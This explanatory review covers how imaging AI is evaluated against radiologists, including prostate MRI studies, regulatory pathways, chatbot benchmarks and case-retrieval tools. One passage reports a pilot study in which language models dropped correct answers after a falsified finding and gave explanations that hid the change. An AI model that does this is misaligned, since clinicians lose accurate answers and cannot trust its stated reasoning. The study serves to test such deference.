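*Prostate-Specific Foundation Models for Enhanced Detection of Clinically Significant Cancer* (2025) compared an AI model with radiologists in 93 men who had their prostates removed. The model had 88.0% sensitivity and 65.4% specificity, while the radiologists had 82.5% and 79.9%. The model's AUC was 0.907, against 0.805 for the radiologists. Part of that gap arises because the model gives finely graded scores, which trace a smooth curve, while radiologists choose among a few categories, which give a few points joined by straight lines with less area underneath. When the curve is just straight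 lines through a single point, the area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity at that point. At the thresholds used in the study, that average is 0.81 for the radiologists and 0.77 for the model.

Researchers can make the comparison cleaner by adjusting the tool's threshold until it matches the physicians on one measure, such as the share of cancers found, and then comparing the other, such as the number of false positives. In the PI-CAI study, according to UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025), the AI produced 50% fewer false positives than the radiologists when it found the same share of cancers, and found 6% more cancers when it produced the same number of false positives. A tool that does better in both comparisons is better at that task on those cases, regardless of whether missed cancers or false positives do more harm.

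### Which physician?

"As good as a physician" can mean as good as an average reader, a specialist, a pair of readers or a team. In *Deep learning–assisted prostate cancer detection on bi-parametric MRI*, Huisman, a prostate imaging researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, warns against comparing AI with weak readers. He puts the AUC of his centre's experts at 0.90, but writes that the "experts" in many AI papers have an AUC of 0.70 to 0.80. In one article, he writes, the AI beat radiologists whose AUC was 0.50, which is chance.

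Radiologists vary widely in accuracy, so a tool that equals even a fairly measured average is better than roughly half of them and worse than the rest. A hospital without a specialist might benefit from it, but a specialist centre that relied on it could do worse than before.

Where two radiologists read each examination, a tool that outperforms one of them may still perform worse than the pair. For example, suppose each radiologist has 80% sensitivity and 93% specificity, and a patient is recalled if either raises a flag. If their errors were independent, the pair would have 96% sensitivity and 86% specificity. In practice the gain is smaller because radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cases, and many programmes settle disagreements by discussion. Still, showing that a tool with 85% sensitivity outperforms individual radiologists does not show that it can replace double reading.

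The comparison also depends on whether radiologists can use the patient's history. They often grade prostate MRI with PI-RADS, a scale from 1 to 5 based on the images alone. University College London Hospitals uses a different five-point score, which lets the radiologist also consider the level of PSA (a protein in the blood that can rise with prostate cancer), earlier biopsies and other information. Comparing a tool with PI-RADS scores therefore leaves out part of what a radiologist would normally use. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) plan to test one prostate tool with and without clinical information on that hospital's patients. They have published only the protocol, and they note that earlier studies have had conflicting results on whether such information improves AI.

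*AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) compared a commercial tool with a strong comparator, the original readings by radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary team. On scans from UK hospitals that hadn't supplied its development data, the tool had 95% sensitivity and 67% specificity, compared with 99% and 73% for the radiologists. The researchers concluded that the tool matched the radiologists, although it scored lower on both measures. The radiologists' 99% is probably too high, because few men have a biopsy after a normal reading. The lack of biopsies doesn't explain the tool's lower specificity as easily.

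Lee, Moon and colleagues (2025) compared a commercial prostate tool with radiologists' clinical reports. Carey reports that when the radiologist's reading was indeterminate, the tool had better specificity at about the same sensitivity. This suggests that the tool could help with indeterminate cases, a benefit that an average across all cases would not show.

### The prostate MRI study of October 2026

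The largest recent comparison is SCARLET-1, published in Radiology in October 2026. It tested PI-CAI-2B, an AI system that looks for clinically significant prostate cancer (cancer above the lowest grade). Its results depend heavily on the reference standard, the comparator and the threshold.

The researchers trained the system on more than 18,000 examinations and tested it on men from three earlier trials. PRIME enrolled men with suspected cancer in 18 cities across 11 countries. STHLM3-MRI in Stockholm and IP1-PROSTAGRAM in and around London were screening trials.

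In the protocol, Saha and colleagues estimate that 33% of the PRIME patients, 67% of those in Stockholm and 59% of those in London had no tissue result or follow-up to confirm a negative reading. For these men, the standard was the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. The researchers therefore used agreement with the standard as their main measure instead of accuracy, and compared how often the AI agreed with how often an average radiologist would.

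Saha and colleagues estimated the average radiologist's agreement with the standard from the 62 PI-CAI radiologists, who had read 400 examinations from the Netherlands and Norway, not the test scans. At the usual threshold for recommending a biopsy, those radiologists agreed with the standard in 89.5% of men with significant cancer and 58.1% of men without it. About 30% of the PRIME patients had significant cancer, so the estimate for PRIME is 0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%. The AI would pass if its agreement was clearly above 62.5%, five points below that estimate.

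| Test group | Men | AUC | AI's agreement with the standard | Estimate for an average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (suspected cancer) | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% | 67.4% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening) | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% | 74.6% (protocol) |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening) | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% | 72.8% |

The AI passed easily in all three groups. In *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist*, Hall (2026) suggests that the gap of about 15 points may reflect better detection, but the study's researchers claim only comparable performance. They were right to be cautious, because the AI and the radiologists used different thresholds. The radiologists' threshold allows many false alarms in order to miss few cancers. For the AI, the researchers chose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one).

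In a simulation in the protocol where 30% of patients are ill, a tool with an AUC of 0.85 agrees with the standard in 77.2% of cases at Youden's index but only 67.0% at the radiologists' specificity. Even a nearly perfect tool reaches only 69.9% at that specificity. So most of the AI's lead in PRIME probably comes from the threshold rather than a better ability to recognise cancer. Saha and colleagues advise hospitals not to use Youden's index in practice and instead to choose a threshold that suits their own patients and biopsy capacity.

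The hurdle was probably also low. All 400 PI-CAI cases had confirmed diagnoses, so the men without cancer included some whose scans looked suspicious. In the new groups, many men were counted as healthy because experts saw nothing suspicious on their scans, and another radiologist would presumably agree about most of them. The 58.1% figure doesn't account for this difference.

At a stricter threshold, the results in men with tissue-confirmed diagnoses differed enough between Stockholm and London that a buyer who saw only one city's results would be misled about the other's. In Stockholm, the AI found over 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists, with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies.

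Performance also varied between hospitals. Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, reports that AUC was below 0.80 at 7 of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 8. AUC was 0.88 on the best images and 0.78 on degraded ones. Some of the variation between sites is probably chance, since PRIME had only about 26 men per city, but the effect of image quality is another reason for a hospital to test the tool on its own scans.

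Guerbet Research, part of a French company that makes contrast agents, developed the algorithm behind PI-CAI-2B. The academic consortium that tested the system had also updated and retrained it, so the study is not an independent evaluation. Publishing the analysis plan in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering result, but it doesn't strengthen the comparator. The study also does not meet the standard in *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection*, in which a specialist committee asks for at least two years of follow-up before a scan counts as a true negative. A prospective international trial, PARADIGM, is now comparing AI with expert radiologists, according to MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026).

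### Reading prostate MRI with the tool's help

A tool that performs as well as radiologists on its own may or may not improve their work when they use it. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* with 61 radiologists from 53 centres in 17 countries. According to AuntMinnie's *AI improves MRI diagnosis of prostate cancer*, the radiologists read 360 examinations between March and July 2024 with an AI system from the PI-CAI project.

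Consultant360's *Multinational Study* reports that radiologists' sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% with the AI, and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Among 1,000 men of whom 300 have significant cancer, that would mean 7 or 8 more cancers found and 24 fewer false alarms. The gain is modest, but it involves no trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Non-experts gained more than experts. The AI alone did better than the radiologists did with its help, so on balance they lost accuracy when they departed from its output.

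Unaided, these radiologists raised false alarms for more than half of the men without significant cancer. Specialists with a patient's full history might have raised fewer and gained less from the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *Multinational Study Reaffirms Value of Adjunctive AI for Prostate MRI* lists further limits that the researchers acknowledged: most of the scans came from one MRI system, the readers used a controlled online workstation, and nobody measured the effect on working time. Several of the researchers belong to the team behind SCARLET-1, so the two studies are not independent.

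*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no significant difference in diagnostic performance between assisted and unassisted reading. Residents changed their scores most often after seeing the AI's output, but their changes apparently did about as much harm as good. However, a study with few readers can miss a small benefit. Together, the two studies suggest that the benefit depends on the reader and the tool, and that a hospital can't infer it from the tool's accuracy alone.

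### What the FDA asks for

Most AI tools reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. If no predicate exists, the company can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new device category and sets the requirements for later devices in it. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that almost all authorisations of AI devices between 1995 and 2026 came through 510(k), and that a large share of later clearances rest on a small number of De Novo decisions.

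The evidence the FDA requires depends on how the tool is used. For software that marks or characterises lesions, its rules generally require evidence that physicians perform better with the software, usually from a reader study. For triage software, the company must show effective triage, which it can usually do by testing the software's sensitivity and specificity without a physician and measuring how quickly alerts arrive. A triage tool can therefore reach hospitals before anyone has tested how radiologists respond to it.

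*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, points out that clearance based on equivalence to a predicate doesn't show that two current devices give comparable results or that either one benefits patients. A hospital choosing between two cleared clot detectors can't rank them by their published figures, because each company tested its detector on its own cases and against its own standard.

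The public summaries of these clearances often leave out even the sample size. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) reviewed companies' submissions for radiology devices and concluded that clinicians need to oversee the devices because of gaps in testing. Lunde looked for registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so the count of 34 devices with such a trial may leave out devices whose trials no summary mentions. A buyer can ask the company for missing details, especially how many readers were tested, how experienced they were, what information they had and how they compared with the tool at the same threshold.

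### The price of narrowness

A comparison on one finding does not measure the rest of the physician's reading. A radiologist who reads a prostate MRI also sees parts of the bladder, the rectum, the pelvic bones and the lymph nodes. PI-CAI-2B produces a score for one kind of cancer, so SCARLET-1 provides no evidence about any other disease on the same scan.

In the example with 1,000 patients, the tool found 5 more ill patients than the radiologists. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 have another important abnormality on the scan, and that radiologists notice 15 of them. If the hospital replaced the radiologists' reading with the tool, it would gain 5 diagnoses and lose 15. If radiologists still read every scan, they would notice those 15 unless the tool's answer distracted them from the rest of the image.

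Adding narrow tools covers more findings but also adds false alarms. Suppose a product checks for 26 findings, each with 95% specificity. If the errors were independent, 74% of patients with none of the 26 conditions would get at least one false flag. At 99% specificity, 23% would. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same difficult scans, which lowers these shares. A hospital still needs to know how many flags a healthy patient triggers in total, and separate tests of each finding don't provide that number.

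### General-purpose models

Chatbots that accept images, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, appear to avoid this problem because a user can ask them about anything in a scan. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests them on difficult diagnoses. The first edition of its benchmark, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), has 50 cases from several types of imaging. The researchers used the chatbots through their ordinary web pages, as a doctor or patient would.

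In September 2025, board-certified radiologists scored 83% on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), trainees scored 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported a score of 51% for the newer model, ahead of the trainees.

The second edition, RadLE 2.0, followed in 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The new scores depend on confidence, so they can't be compared with the first edition's percentages. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses the same number,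 and "I don't know" scores zero.

Subtracting points for confident errors can change which model ranks best. Suppose one model always answers with full confidence and is right in 120 of the 200 cases and wrong in 80. If each correct answer earns 10 points and each error loses 10, it scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. Another model is right in 100 cases, wrong in 20 and declines to answer 80, so it scores 1,000 − 200 = 800. The second model gets fewer cases right but is safer for a radiologist to work with, because the answers it gives are more often correct. Several models in the test made many errors with high confidence, and open-weight models and those built for medicine did especially badly.

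Even a perfect score on RadLE could not be used to estimate sensitivity or specificity for any disease, because the cases are deliberately difficult and there are too few of each disease.

A model may also have learned the answers to public questions in training. Mercor, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, wrote 200 new medical image questions in the style of a public benchmark. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public questions and 64.7% on the new ones. Opus 5 fell from 79.8% to 64.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 83.5% to 62.7%. Memorised answers could explain the lower scores, but so could harder questions, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are needed.

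Direct comparisons of specialised and general models often test something other than reading images. In a study described in TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI*, 10 clinicians rated summaries of 200 CT reports from cancer patients without knowing who or what had written them. The specialised model's summaries were about as complete and correct as the radiologists', while GPT-4.1 wrote about twice as many words. Staff at Rad AI, which makes the specialised model, co-authored the study. Both models worked from the text of reports, so the study doesn't show how well either reads images.

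The two kinds of system need different tests:

| | Narrow tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixed before the test | Whatever the user types |
| Output | A flag or score that a program can mark | Often free text that experts have to grade |
| Error rates | One pair (sensitivity and specificity) per finding | A pair for every finding, which may change with the wording of the question |
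| Test cases | The developer knows which images it trained on | Training data may include published cases and answers |
| Version | The company clears and releases a fixed product | The provider may change the model behind the same web page |

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review of general medical image models, recommends that evaluations of systems that assist physicians measure whether clinicians become more accurate or faster, and report results by site, device and patient group. Narrow tools have the same requirements, but a general model has to meet them for every question it might answer. A hospital that wants to use a general model for one task can make the test manageable by fixing the model version, the wording of the question and the form of the answer, then running the model on verified local cases. The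 error rates apply only to that question, and the hospital has to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

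## Searching verified cases and references during a reading

A narrow tool is built for the question its developer chose, so it may not help a radiologist who has found something unfamiliar in a scan and wants to know what it could be. The radiologist usually types a description into Google or Radiopaedia, an online reference edited by radiologists, but this works poorly when the pattern is hard to put into words. Similar-case search software uses the image itself as the query and returns past cases that look like it, with their diagnoses.

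### How a similar-case search works

Suppose a resident, a physician in specialist training, reads the chest CT of a patient with interstitial lung disease. The term covers more than 200 disorders that inflame or scar the lung tissue. Many are rare, and different ones can produce the same hazy or honeycombed areas on CT. Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *AI co-pilot*, describe how a search runs in software from Siemens Healthineers:

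1. The resident draws an outline around the abnormal area on one slice.
2. A neural network on a server turns the slice and the outline into a list of numbers, a kind of fingerprint.
3. The server compares this fingerprint with those of 13,658 regions that an expert marked on the scans of 621 patients. Between them, these patients had 69 lung diseases.
4. The screen shows the eight diseases with the closest matches, with example images and a link to a reference text on each disease.
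5. The resident compares the examples with the patient's scan and decides whether any of them fits.

The closeness of two fingerprints is the ordinary straight-line distance between them. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the numbers for the patient's region and r₁, r₂ and so on those for a stored region, then:

distance = √((q₁ − r₁)² + (q₂ − r₂)² + …)

If each fingerprint had only two numbers, a patient's region at (0.2, 0.7) would be 0.14 from a stored region at (0.3, 0.6) and 0.92 from one at (0.9, 0.1), so the software would rank the first stored region higher. During training, developers adjust the network until regions with the same kind of abnormality get similar numbers and regions with different kinds get dissimilar ones.

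A search tool has no sensitivity or specificity of its own, unlike a tool that classifies scans at a set threshold, because the same search results can lead one radiologist to the right diagnosis and another to a wrong one. Testers can measure how often the retrieved cases share the patient's diagnosis, but only a reader study can show whether those cases help radiologists. The search also starts after someone has noticed an abnormality, so it cannot help find a tumour that the radiologist overlooked.

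The labels in these databases are sometimes imaging patterns rather than diagnoses. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation of chest CTs* (2022), Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues tested a prototype from the Viennese company contextflow that searches 6,542 scans, which experts had labelled with 19 patterns such as "honeycombing" or "emphysema". The software shows similar regions and lists diseases that can cause the pattern, and the radiologist has to decide which disease it is.

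### Studies in which readers saw each scan twice

In a Korean study led by Jooae Choe, eight readers diagnosed 80 chest CTs in two sessions two weeks apart, according to AuntMinnie. The readers ranged from thoracic specialists to physicians outside radiology. In the second session, they also saw the three most similar scans for each CT, drawn from a database of 288 patients with four kinds of interstitial lung disease. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and agreement between readers (kappa) rose from 0.32 to 0.47.

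The 80 test scans came from the same 288 patients as the database. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, point out that software may do better on cases from its own database than on new ones. They also report that the Korean software matched the disease class of the test scan 80% of the time. If so, readers would have scored about 80% by copying the retrieved diagnosis, rather than the 60.9% they reached.

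A follow-up, *Influence of content-based image retrieval on the accuracy and inter-reader agreement* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on more scans but with fewer readers. Three radiologists classified 321 CT scans by how well they fitted usual interstitial pneumonia, a common pattern of lung scarring, first without the search and then with it. Coreline Soft, which sells the related product, reports significant gains in accuracy and agreement, with the largest improvement in cases of intermediate likelihood, but gives no figures.

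In both Korean studies, readers used the search in the later reading, so its measured benefit includes any gain from reading the scans a second time. If a second reading without the search would have raised accuracy from 46% to 50%, the search would account for 11 of the 15 points gained. A crossover design, or a control group that read every scan twice without the search, would separate the two effects.

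Haubold and colleagues tried another way to rule out the effect of a second look. Five residents at a German university hospital diagnosed 50 CT scans without any references, and again at least three months later with the search. They could name up to three diseases per scan. On average, they included the correct one in 9.2 of 50 cases without the search and 16.8 with it. A year later, three of them read the scans again without the search. If repetition helped much, their scores should have been significantly higher than in the round with the search, but they were not. When the three reread the scans with the search that same day, their scores rose significantly.

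These checks make it unlikely that repetition explains the whole gain. But with three readers, a moderate effect could easily go undetected, and rereading on the same day is itself a second look. A larger weakness, which Haubold and colleagues acknowledge, is that the residents had no book or website in the first round, so the study can't show whether the search is better than a good textbook.

The same objection applies to the largest gains in this literature. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System for the Differentiation*, Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) had three medical students and three residents diagnose 50 lung scans unaided and then, two months later, with Siemens software. The students' accuracy rose from 30.0% to 85.3% and the residents' from 60.7% to 93.3%. The software also included a textbook and a filter for clinical features such as smoking.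 The researchers had picked patients whose diseases were in the database, which a reader in practice can't count on.

Böttcher and colleagues tested the same product at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, and let readers use other references throughout. Two residents read 14 scans without the search and, six weeks later, with it. They made 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 the first time (35.7%) and 13 the second (46.4%). The abstract compares 35.7% with 53.6%, but the higher figure comes from 14 other scans. One resident made three more correct diagnoses the second time, and the other's score did not change.

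The residents read the 14 other scans twice, weeks apart, and could use the search in both sessions, which provides a rough check on the effect of repetition. They were right in 15 of 28 readings each session, but the median time per case fell from 159 to 102.5 seconds. So repetition made these two residents much faster but no more accurate. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to distrust any claim of time saved that is based on rereading the same scans.

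### Studies without a second look

In the Vienna study, eight radiologists read 54 chest CTs each, 27 without the search and 27 others with it. The full set had 108 scans and 22 verified diagnoses, including "no disease". Readers could use books and websites in both phases. Röhrich and colleagues report in the abstract that accuracy was 34.7% without the search and 42.2% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up:

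| | Looked something up | Looked nothing up | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the search | 33 of 95 correct (34.7%) | 64 of 121 (52.9%) | 97 of 216 (44.9%) |
| With the search | 65 of 154 correct (42.2%) | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 100 of 214 (46.7%) |

Accuracy rose by less than two points over all readings. It rose more than that both in readings where radiologists looked something up and in readings where they didn't, because some cases moved from the second group to the first. Radiologists look things up when a case is hard, and once this took only a few clicks, they also did it for cases of medium difficulty. These cases were easier than those already in the first group and harder than those left in the second, so moving them raised both averages without adding many correct diagnoses.

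Mean reading time fell from 279 seconds without the search to 222 seconds with it. The reduction was 31% after adjusting for the reader and for whether the reader looked anything up. Practice may explain part of it, because the phase with the search came 9 to 15 months after the phase without it, and the residents had written a median of 228 more chest CT reports in between. Readings without any lookups also became faster, falling from 186 to 115 seconds, although the search can't have sped them up directly. Several of the researchers worked for contextflow.

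*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, a 2024 preprint by Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, is the best-designed of these studies. They recruited 36 radiologists, most with little or no experience of MRI of the eye socket, and gave each one eight cases out of 48. Each radiologist could use the search for four cases and only the usual references for the other four, and half had the search first. Nobody read a case twice. A specialist marked a diagnosis as correct if it would have led to the right treatment, without knowing which references the radiologist had used.

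When the search was available, the radiologists were right in 73.6% of readings, compared with 63.2% when it was not (p = 0.049). The average time was almost the same, at 257 seconds with the search and 260 without. The abstract reports larger differences, with 55.9% of readings right using only the usual references, 70.6% using only the search and 83.3% using both. But the radiologists chose what to consult. When they had no search and consulted nothing, they were right about 80% of the time, presumably because these cases were easy. The 55.9% figure excludes those readings, so it mainly describes cases that readers found hard.

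The comparison by availability is fairer because the researchers, not the readers, decided who could use the search for each case. The table below uses this comparison for all the studies.

| Study | Readers | Scans | Read each scan twice? | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Time per case without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean lung CT study | 8 | 80 | Yes | 46.1% | 60.9% | Not given |
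| Haubold and colleagues | 5 | 50 | Yes | 18.4% | 33.6% | 205 s, 251 s |
| Pogarell and colleagues, students | 3 | 50 | Yes | 30.0% | 85.3% | Not measured |
| Pogarell and colleagues, residents | 3 | 50 | Yes | 60.7% | 93.3% | Not measured |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 | 14 | Yes | 35.7% | 46.4% | 166 s, 145 s (medians) |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 | 108 | No | 44.9% | 46.7% | 279 s, 222 s |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 | 48 | No | 63.2% | 73.6% | 260 s, 257 s |

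Access to ordinary references seems to matter at least as much as the second look. Haubold and colleagues and Pogarell and colleagues compared the search with no help, and accuracy rose by 15 to 55 points. In the other four studies, readers could use their usual references when reading without the search (for the Korean study, this is according to Rumberger and colleagues), and accuracy rose by 2 to 15 points. The studies differ in other ways, such as the readers' experience and the number of possible diseases. Still, a hospital whose radiologists already use Radiopaedia should expect a gain nearer the lower range.

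The same difference helps explain the reading times. Residents in Haubold and colleagues' study had nothing to consult without the search, so it could only add time. The extra time shrank as they learned the software, and in the second half of the cases, readings averaged 186 seconds without the search and 200 with it. Where readers already had other references, the search mostly replaced them. In the eye-socket study, readers consulted Radiopaedia in 60% of readings without the search and 18% with it.

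### Language models that look things up

A radiologist can also ask a question of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model may answer from its training data, which can be out of date or wrong. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a collection of texts and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question.

In *RadioRAG*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2025) built such a system using articles from Radiopaedia. A model extracts up to five key phrases from the question, and the software fetches five articles for each. It splits the articles into passages, converts the passages and the question into lists of numbers, and picks the three passages closest to the question. Similar-case search works the same way, but with images instead of text. The model under test must then answer in one sentence from those passages or reply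 that it doesn't know.

The researchers tested six models on 80 questions made from published cases. The questions described the images in words and included no images.

| Model | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 55% |
| Llama3-8B | 58% | 59% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66% | 74% |
| Llama3-70B | 66% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 79% |

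Only Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5-turbo improved by a statistically significant amount. Mistral-7B did not improve at all on these questions, although it did on a separate set of 24. GPT-4's training data probably covered most of what the articles contained.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested these six models in April 2024. *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, including GPT-5, on the 80 questions and the 24 others. It also added a more thorough method, in which the software researches each possible answer separately, searches again if the results are poor, and writes a report with citations for the model to use. Average accuracy was 67% without a search, 69% with a single search and 75% with the thorough method.

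Small models gained the most accuracy from retrieval. Qwen 2.5-7B, for example, went from 55% to 71% with the thorough method. GPT-5 scored 82% alone, 80% with a single search and 88% with the thorough method, but neither change was statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 scored 82% alone and slightly less with either method. For the six largest models together, neither method produced a significant gain. These figures don't cover GPT-5's successors, but the trend suggests that retrieval will add less accuracy as models learn more in training.

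The thorough method raised the average time per question from 54 to 324 seconds, about as long as a radiologist in the reader studies took to diagnose a whole scan. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant, with nothing wrong or off-topic in it, for only 48 of the 104 questions. On those 48, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, it rose only from about 66% to 70%, based on the published averages.

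Wind and colleagues also gave the retrieved text to one radiologist, whose score rose from 51% to 68%, a larger gain than most of the models showed. But this radiologist had already answered the same 104 questions without the text, so seeing them a second time may account for some of the gain here too.

A strong model may still need retrieval for facts it can't have learned, such as a hospital's own protocols, or to give a source that the radiologist can check. Erizhokov, Gordeev and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Multireader Evaluation of Radiological RAG-System*, built a system for questions about safety rules, scan protocols, reference values and report templates. It answers only from 1,049 documents that radiologists in Moscow selected and checked. Sixteen radiologists rated the accuracy of its answers to 400 questions at an average of 4.53 out of 5. In a separate set of 77 questions,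 experts found no invented statements, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

### What a database leaves out

These studies used versions of the Siemens database that held 69 to 79 diseases, while more than 200 interstitial lung disorders are known. If a patient's disease is missing from the database, the software still ranks the nearest matches and shows a full list of wrong diagnoses. A developer could set a maximum distance beyond which the software reports no match, but it would then also return no results for patients whose disease is in the database but looks unusual.

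Böttcher and colleagues note that the database also has no normal scans, so a resident who marks a harmless shadow gets a list of diseases. They consider this risk small because the residents recognised every normal scan in the study, but there were only four.

Most of the tests can't show how often gaps in a database matter. Pogarell and colleagues chose patients whose diseases were in the database, and Erizhokov and colleagues had experts write the 400 questions from documents in the collection, so the right answer was always available. A hospital can measure the gaps by counting how many consecutive difficult cases, or how many of the questions its radiologists asked in a month, have an answer in the database.

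Filling gaps in a reference database can lower the quality of the rest. To cover extremely rare diseases, the developers of the Siemens database had to include old scans that hospitals had stored only as 5 mm slices. At the time of Haubold and colleagues' study, the search therefore accepted only 5 mm slices, although guidelines for lung scarring recommend thinner ones. Erizhokov and colleagues instead left out six textbooks because converting the pages to text had introduced too many errors.

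### Similar images with different diagnoses

Software that ranks cases by appearance can return the wrong disease even when the database contains the right one. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* reports that the five nearest scans scored an average of 4.37 for visual similarity on a scale from 1 to 5. When the patient had an interstitial lung disease, 94% of these scans also showed one. When the patient had some other lung disease, only 64% belonged to the same broad group.

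The results also depend on which regions the user marks. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, the top result shared at least one visible pattern with the marked region in 45 of the residents' 61 searches. This is a lenient test, since two different diseases can share a pattern. The resident who marked about two regions per patient got a match more often (78%) than the resident who usually marked one (71%) and the expert who always marked one (67%). There were too few searches to establish that marking more regions is better, but retrieval results from one group of users may not hold for another.

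### Entries that go out of date

A confirmed diagnosis can become outdated when specialists change the disease categories. The Korean database, with scans from 2000 to 2015, has a class called chronic hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic lung disease. Böttcher and colleagues (2025) instead divide hypersensitivity pneumonitis into fibrotic and non-fibrotic forms. Someone has to relabel the older cases, which may require rechecking the scans and records.

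Rules and guidelines change more often than disease categories. When Erizhokov and colleagues' experts checked the sources, they found laws that newer versions had replaced and removed them by hand. The researchers write that the system still needs automated updating. A system that searches Radiopaedia when a question is asked avoids this problem, but the hospital cannot control what the articles contain on a given day.

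### Trusting a source because of who it is

Retrieved material seems authoritative because an expert confirmed the case or an editor approved the article. In August 2026, Roy, Rashid and Mia tested how language models respond to a false finding from different sources (*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*). They gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then answered again after receiving a false finding, presented either as output from an image-analysis tool it could call or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

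Opus 5, the strongest of the four models, had answered 13 of the comparison questions correctly. It gave up 1 of those answers when the false finding came from the tool and 10 when it came from the "radiologist". Haiku 4.5, the weakest, gave up most of its correct answers either way. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned the conflict. In one case, Opus 5 described a normally curved diaphragm in its first answer and a flattened one after the false finding.

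The experiment doesn't prove that the word "radiologist" made the difference. The model always received the radiologist's finding, in ordinary prose, but received the tool's finding only if it requested it, and as structured data. Opus 5 may also ignore this kind of tool, since it gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's output was true or false. Roy and colleagues describe their work as a small pilot and acknowledge these problems. They also cite an earlier experiment in which wrong advice misled clinicians whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

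The audit did not test retrieval or physicians. But a passage retrieved from a reference work, like the radiologist's sentence, is text from a respected source. If it affects models the same way, an outdated article could override a correct reading of the image, and the user would not be able to tell from the explanation that this had happened.

### Over-reliance on retrieved cases

None of these reader studies directly measured how often retrieved cases led a radiologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. Rumberger and colleagues state that they did not evaluate this risk. In their study, accuracy with the search was lower for 9 of 48 cases and 5 of 36 radiologists. With about three readings per case in each condition, chance alone would produce some of these decreases.

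Haubold and colleagues argue that misleading cases had no major impact in their study, because no resident scored worse with the search. But the search could have caused errors without lowering a resident's total score, as long as it corrected at least as many. One resident, for example, went from 7 correct diagnoses to 14. The search could have corrected seven errors and caused none, or corrected ten and caused three.

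Indirect evidence on whether readers rely too much on the search is mixed. The Korean readers were right less often than the retrieved diagnoses, which suggests that they did not follow those diagnoses blindly. When Böttcher and colleagues made the search compulsory, the residents judged its results relevant in only 11 of 28 readings. However, the median time these residents spent looking at the scan fell from 104 to 54 seconds, while the time they spent looking things up rose from 31 to 81 seconds. Some of that fall comes from having seen the scans before, but viewing time fell only from 88.5 to 70 seconds on the 14 scans where the search was optional both times.

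A direct test would resemble the one Roy and colleagues ran on models. Researchers would take scans that a radiologist had diagnosed correctly without help, show the radiologist similar-looking cases with a different diagnosis, and count how often the radiologist switched. A simpler check can be done without new readings in any study where each reader saw every scan with and without the search. Researchers can count the diagnoses that went from right to wrong with the search separately from those that went from wrong to right.

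## Dividing cases between the tool and the radiologist

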